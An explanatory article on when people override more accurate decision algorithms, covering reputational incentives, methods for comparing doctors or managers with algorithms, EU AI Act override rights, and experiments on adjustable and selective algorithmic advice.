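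Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge gets less blame for a mistake when the algorithm also recommended leniency.

### Overriding to look skilled

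In other jobs, following the algorithm may damage a person's reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who override an algorithm they know is more accurate than they are, because following it would make them look dispensable.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely things will happen. He knows whether he is more or less accurate than the algorithm, but his manager thinks the chances are even. The manager sees the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome. The worker wants her to think he is highly skilled, because his future pay depends on it.

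Decisions would be most accurate if skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled workers followed the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove to the manager that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too. They would stop only when bad overrides were so common that overriding no longer impressed the manager enough to be worth the risk.

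Suppose a skilled worker is right 90% of the time, the algorithm 75% and an unskilled worker 60%. With these numbers, Weitzner's equations imply that an unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm overrides it about 66% of the time. The table shows the probability that the manager then assigns to a worker being skilled.

| | Forecast turns out right | Forecast turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
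| Worker overrides the algorithm | 69% | 27% |
| Worker goes along with the algorithm | 55% | 14% |

When an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, he has a one in three chance of being right. If he overrides it, the manager's confidence in him ends up at 69% if he is right and 27% if he is wrong, which averages out to 41%. The average is also 41% if he follows the algorithm, so on average he loses nothing by overriding it. Following the algorithm is safer, but he gets less credit when it is right and more discredit when it is wrong.

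This makes the firm's forecasts less accurate. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, forecasts would be right 82.5% of the time. In equilibrium they are right about 77.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 75% the firm would get from either the workers or the algorithm alone. The result can also be worse than the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers almost never defer to the algorithm, so forecasts are right 58.5% of the time.

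A less accurate algorithm leads unskilled workers to override it more often, even when it is still more accurate than they are. An override is then less likely to be wrong. It is also a more convincing sign of skill, because skilled workers have more reason to disagree with the algorithm.

In the first example, both kinds of worker override the algorithm in about 30% of cases, but skilled workers are right in 75% of their overrides and unskilled workers in 33%. This resembles the bail court, where better and worse judges overrode the algorithm equally often. Weitzner cites the bail results as consistent with the model but allows that some judges may have been mistaken. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because judges who sincerely overrated themselves could produce the same pattern. Also, when the public was watching, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow the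 algorithm's advice to jail people, which is not what someone trying to show off independent judgment would do.

Weitzner's model suits a company treasurer forecasting cash flow better than a judge or a doctor with a long list of cases. Weitzner notes that the model applies to decisions that are important and fairly rare, because otherwise the manager soon learns how skilled the worker is from his results. The manager must also see the outcome whatever the worker decides, and she often can't in bail or hiring decisions. Some evidence suggests that people think less of experts who rely on algorithms. Weitzner cites a study by Shaffer and others (2013) in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations.

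So a person who has overridden a better algorithm for years may still know that it is better. The unskilled worker in the model would follow the algorithm if his manager couldn't see its recommendations, because she then couldn't tell that he was following it. A firm could test for this motive by hiding the recommendations from managers for a while and checking whether workers override less. Weitzner warns that a firm may find it hard to keep a promise to hide the recommendations, because looking at them would help it find out which workers are skilled.

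## Ways to find out who is more accurate while keeping the override

A hospital can let its doctor overrule the algorithm on any patient and still find out which of them is more accurate. The easiest way is to have her enter her own judgment before the software shows its recommendation, store both the judgment and the recommendation, and score them once the outcome is known. This takes her a few seconds per patient.

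A person has to record her own judgment before she sees the algorithm's, because people drift towards a number they have seen. In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Those who saw a model's forecast first were free to ignore it, but their own forecasts differed from it by only 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who hadn't seen it.

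After long exposure to an algorithm, a person's estimates can stop being independent, even when she makes them before seeing the algorithm's. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 online participants estimate the risk that real defendants had violated the terms of their pretrial release. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew which ones had committed violations. Participants who never saw the algorithm's estimates put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were unusually accurate in those cases. Participants who saw the algorithm's estimate after making each of their own almost never answered zero, apparently because the algorithm never did. A hospital that wants to know how accurate its doctor is on her own should therefore start recording her judgments before it introduces the algorithm.

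### Counting disagreements

The hospital can then count who is right when the two disagree, as in the cinema example. If they are equally accurate, each will win about half of the disagreements, so the hospital is in effect testing whether a coin is fair. The number of disagreements it needs is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5)]²

where *q* is the share that the algorithm really wins. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a winner when the two are equally good to 5%. The 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table assumes that the two disagree on 30% of cases.

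| Share of disagreements the algorithm wins | Lead in overall accuracy | Disagreements needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3 points | 783 | 2,600 |
| 60% | 6 points | 194 | 650 |
| 70% | 12 points | 47 | 160 |

In the middle row, the hospital could conclude that the algorithm is better if it was right in at least 111 of the 194 cases. A doctor with 20 such patients a week would reach 194 cases in about eight months. Scoring the doctor and the algorithm on the same patients saves a lot of time. If she is right 70% of the time and the algorithm 76%, comparing her record on one set of patients with the algorithm's record on another would take about 1,700 patients.

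Pooling the records of ten doctors would be faster but would only show how the doctors do on average. Some may be better than the algorithm, as some of the bail judges were. The hospital should also fix the number of cases in advance. If it checks the tally every week and stops as soon as one side is clearly ahead, it will mistake luck for a real difference much more than 5% of the time.

When people forecast a probability or a quantity, counting how often they match or beat the algorithm can mislead. Noti and Chen's participants who got no advice were at least as close to the truth as the algorithm in 52% of cases. But the algorithm's average squared error was about 0.20, compared with 0.28 for those participants, presumably because people made larger errors when they were wrong. Before it sees the results, an organisation should decide whether it cares more about how often each is closer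 or about average error.

### When half of the disagreements have no outcome

Recording both opinions works well for weather or sales forecasts. It doesn't work for biopsies, because the doctor's decision determines which disagreements anyone can score. With the better algorithm from the opening example, her disagreements with it over 1,000 patients look like this:

| | Patients | Algorithm right |
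|---|---|---|
| She suspects cancer, algorithm clears | 170 | 162 (95%) |
| She sees nothing, algorithm flags | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| All disagreements | 260 | 180 (69%) |

The same doctor, algorithm and patients can produce different results depending on whose judgment the doctor follows. If she always follows her own impression, she biopsies only the patients in the first row, and the algorithm seems to be right in 95% of disagreements. If she always follows the algorithm, she biopsies only those in the second row, and it seems to be right in 20%.

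The 20% is also misleading because it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting on those flags means 72 needless biopsies to catch 18 cancers, which is worth it if a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a needless biopsy. The hospital should weight the mistakes accordingly.

### Checking a random sample

To fill in the missing row, the hospital could check a random sample of the patients who would not otherwise have been biopsied. If the doctor usually follows her own impression, the hospital needs outcomes only for the 90 patients whom the algorithm alone flagged, not for the 650 whom both would send home. If it picks 30 of the 90 at random, each result represents three patients.

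In a sample of 30, the hospital would find about 6 cancers. That is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 39%, a range that includes the doctor's action threshold of 12.5%. So the hospital would have to keep sampling well beyond the first 1,000 patients to find out whether she should act on these flags.

Whether it is right to biopsy someone partly to test an algorithm depends on how much that patient stands to lose. If the doctor thinks the algorithm is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, a patient whom only the algorithm flagged has about a 10% chance of cancer, just below the doctor's threshold for a biopsy. On average, a biopsy would do this patient slightly more harm than good, with a net harm about a fifth of that of a needless biopsy. The net harm is almost five times as large for a patient whom both the doctor and the algorithm would send home. Sampling from the cases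 where they disagree is therefore easier to justify, and it is also more informative, though the patient still has to agree to the biopsy. A less invasive check, such as a second scan after six months, may be enough, but it takes longer and may miss slow-growing tumours.

The harm from a test is easier to accept when it falls on the organisation that wants to learn. A lender can approve a few small loans that its algorithm would grant but its officers would refuse. If some borrowers default, the lender loses money, although a borrower who can't repay is also worse off.

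### Letting chance decide the close calls

An employer could settle some disagreements at random. The manager marks the applicants she considers close calls, and when her recommendation on one of them differs from the algorithm's, a random draw decides which recommendation to follow. Over time, the employer hires some people whom only she recommended and others whom only the algorithm recommended, and neither group is hand-picked. If 60% of the first group and 70% of the second would succeed, the employer would need about 350 hires of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so this method suits large firms.

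The result applies only to close calls, so a manager who loses most of the draws may still be right to override the algorithm when she feels sure. She should be able to take an applicant out of the draw beforehand if she has information that the algorithm can't use. If she vetoes a result afterwards, analysts should keep the applicant in the group that the draw assigned. Otherwise she could improve her score by vetoing the cases she expected to lose.

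Deciding bail by lottery would be hard to defend, because few people would accept jailing someone by chance, and releasing a defendant by chance puts other people at risk. A court can get some of the evidence that a lottery would give, and still leave every judge full discretion, by assigning cases to judges at random, as the city that Angelova and colleagues studied more or less did.

An organisation can also randomise whether the decision maker sees the algorithm's recommendation. She still makes every decision, and the organisation can measure whether the advice improves her decisions. The advice might not improve them even if the algorithm is more accurate than she is, because she may ignore it.

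### When the law requires an override

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act limits how strictly an employer or hospital can make people follow an algorithm. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output in any given case.

The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for algorithms in regulated products such as medical devices, according to a July 2026 National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Simple points formulas that people write by hand may fall outside the Act.

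Recording both the person's and the algorithm's opinions, or checking a sample of cases, doesn't limit the person's right to override. Choosing at random which opinion to follow seems compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act if the person can veto the result, but requiring her to follow the algorithm in certain cases would be hard to reconcile with it. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output, but it has no similar provision about overriding a system that is more accurate than they are.

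### Smaller overrides

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also measured how much more willing people are to use an algorithm they can adjust. They told 288 laboratory participants that a model's forecasts of students' maths percentiles were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants who could only use the forecasts unchanged or not use the model chose it 32% of the time. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles chose it 76% of the time, and those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts chose it 73% of the time.

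The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Most of them didn't use the full adjustment allowed. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3. In a further study, the option to adjust also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, so the effect isn't specific to algorithms.

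Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts clearly makes them more willing to use it. The evidence on whether it also helps them learn how accurate the algorithm is comes mostly from the third study, in which 818 people made two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, the researchers had some participants use the model unchanged and let others adjust it. After seeing the average error of that round's forecasts, participants chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves than the other group did.

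The feedback gave people little evidence about whether the model was more accurate than they were. People who adjusted the model saw the error of their final forecasts, not the model's own error on the same students. Someone who knew that the model was usually off by 17.5 and saw that her adjusted forecasts were off by 20 could suspect that her changes had made things worse, but the students might just have been hard to predict. The people who had to use the model made no forecasts of their own, so they learned nothing about their own accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this may have contributed to these people's preference for their own judgment. They also suggest that people who enjoyed having some control may simply have come to like the model more.

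Tighter limits improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust freely were off by 20.3, and those who worked without the model by 24.5. But participants had no information about the students beyond what the model used. A merchant who knows that a road is about to close would do worse under a tight limit than with free adjustment.

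Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the idea again with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the model's forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day. The graphs made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs.

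Here, people who could adjust the model's forecasts freely did at least as well as those who could adjust them only within a limit. One reason may be that everyone in the free group saw the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of the limited group chose not to use the model and worked without them. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts.

For biopsy decisions, the closest equivalent to letting people move a forecast by 2 percentiles is to limit how many times a doctor can override the algorithm. She would then have to biopsy some flagged patients she would otherwise not have biopsied, and would see results she would normally miss. But she would give up the overrides she felt least sure about, so those results would be a poor guide to whether her other overrides were right. She might also run out of overrides before a case where she had a very good reason for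 one, and under Article 14 a strict limit would probably be unlawful for a high-risk system.

### Showing where the algorithm is weak

Telling people an algorithm's overall accuracy seems to do little. It made no difference in Kovach and colleagues' experiment with faces, and Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Beyond Predictions*. In the second study, 272 participants judged whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000. The algorithm was right 80% of the time, and participants learned after every case whether their own answer was right.

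| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Its prediction, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the algorithm, though that comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the people without the algorithm separately. Both groups also did slightly better than the algorithm alone. These results make sense because a person deciding whether to override needs to know how likely the algorithm is to be wrong in that case, and an overall figure is the same for every case. But people who saw the algorithm's confidence were also more likely to go along with errors it made with high confidence. The researchers chose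 the cases so that these were half of its errors.

The decision maker also needs to recognise when she knows something that the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have useful extra information. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a manager predicts 140. Actual sales may be 140 if she has heard about an outdoor festival, but 100 if she just has a feeling. If she always orders the midpoint, 120, she is off by 20 in both cases.

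It might help to ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than asking for their own forecast. The manager with only a feeling should then answer zero. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this approach, which leads to more accurate predictions in its mathematical models because people's forecasts contain random error. A company could also record the reason for each adjustment and later check which kinds of reason improved the forecast. But it should still ask for her full forecast on some cases, because adjustments alone don't show how accurate she would be without the algorithm.

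### Giving advice only some of the time

An accurate algorithm may be of little help to someone who already has most of the information it uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the information an algorithm adds to a person's own is one of two main forces that determine whether its help improves her decisions. So it may be better for a system to offer advice only when the advice would add information.

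Noti and Chen built such a system for their defendant task. They trained a second model on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify cases where the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. Each participant entered an estimate, and the system showed the algorithm's estimate only in those cases (about 37%). Scores in the table are 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better.

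| When participants saw the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.801 |

People were also more likely to follow the advice when they saw it less often. They adopted it exactly in 74% of the cases where the system showed it selectively and their own estimate differed, compared with 31% when it always appeared. Among people shown advice at random, those who happened to see less of it followed it more often. No real system could match the second-to-last row, because that would require knowing the outcome in advance.

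However, selective advice gives the person a distorted picture of the algorithm. Noti and Chen's figures imply that about two thirds of the advice people saw was closer to the truth than their own estimate. If they had seen the algorithm's estimate every time, it would have been closer in only 37.5% of cases. Someone who judges the algorithm by the advice she sees will overrate it, so the organisation should store the hidden recommendations and score those too. Participants' first estimates came closer to the algorithm's accuracy over time, but they improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants had done.

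Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people respond to the mere fact that an AI withholds advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The researchers told half of them that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed beneficial, but it actually withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions.

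On the last two decisions, when everyone got advice again, the people who rated their own financial skill highest accepted it 53% of the time if the adviser had sometimes given no advice earlier, and 38% if it always had. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often after the gaps in advice (68% against 73%), which may be chance. The gaps seem to have kept the self-rated experts from starting to disregard the advice. When their first answer was wrong, the experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance held steady among those who sometimes got none. The researchers suggest that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

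Nobody in this experiment found out whether the advice was right, so the experts can't have learned about its accuracy from results. The advice was always sound, and they might have accepted bad advice just as readily. A hospital could occasionally withhold recommendations to keep experienced doctors reading them, but it would still need data on outcomes to know whether the doctors should follow them.

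### An algorithm that teaches

An algorithm could also choose what to show a person with her future decisions in mind. In Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, the algorithm decides which test results a doctor uses, and she interprets them according to her own beliefs. Each test has a true weight *a* in predicting the disease, and the doctor believes that the weight is *h*. Her expected squared error is

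error = sum of (*a* − *h*)² over the tests she uses + sum of *a*² over the tests she doesn't use

The paper gives an example with three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor thinks they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she badly overrates the first test, which is the most informative. Her error is 0.2525 if she uses all three tests and 0.0925 if she uses only the second and third, so for a single patient the algorithm should withhold the first test from her.

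Suppose that she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she uses all three tests from the start, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If the algorithm withholds the first test, her error stays at about 0.09 for every patient. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests. More generally, Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests the more weight it gives to future decisions or the more efficiently the person learns.

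An algorithm that optimises only for the current patient can therefore keep a doctor ignorant by working around her mistakes. But the model assumes that she eventually learns the true weight of any test she keeps using, which normally requires finding out which patients had the disease. If she never found out, she would keep misreading the best test, and using it would make every diagnosis worse.
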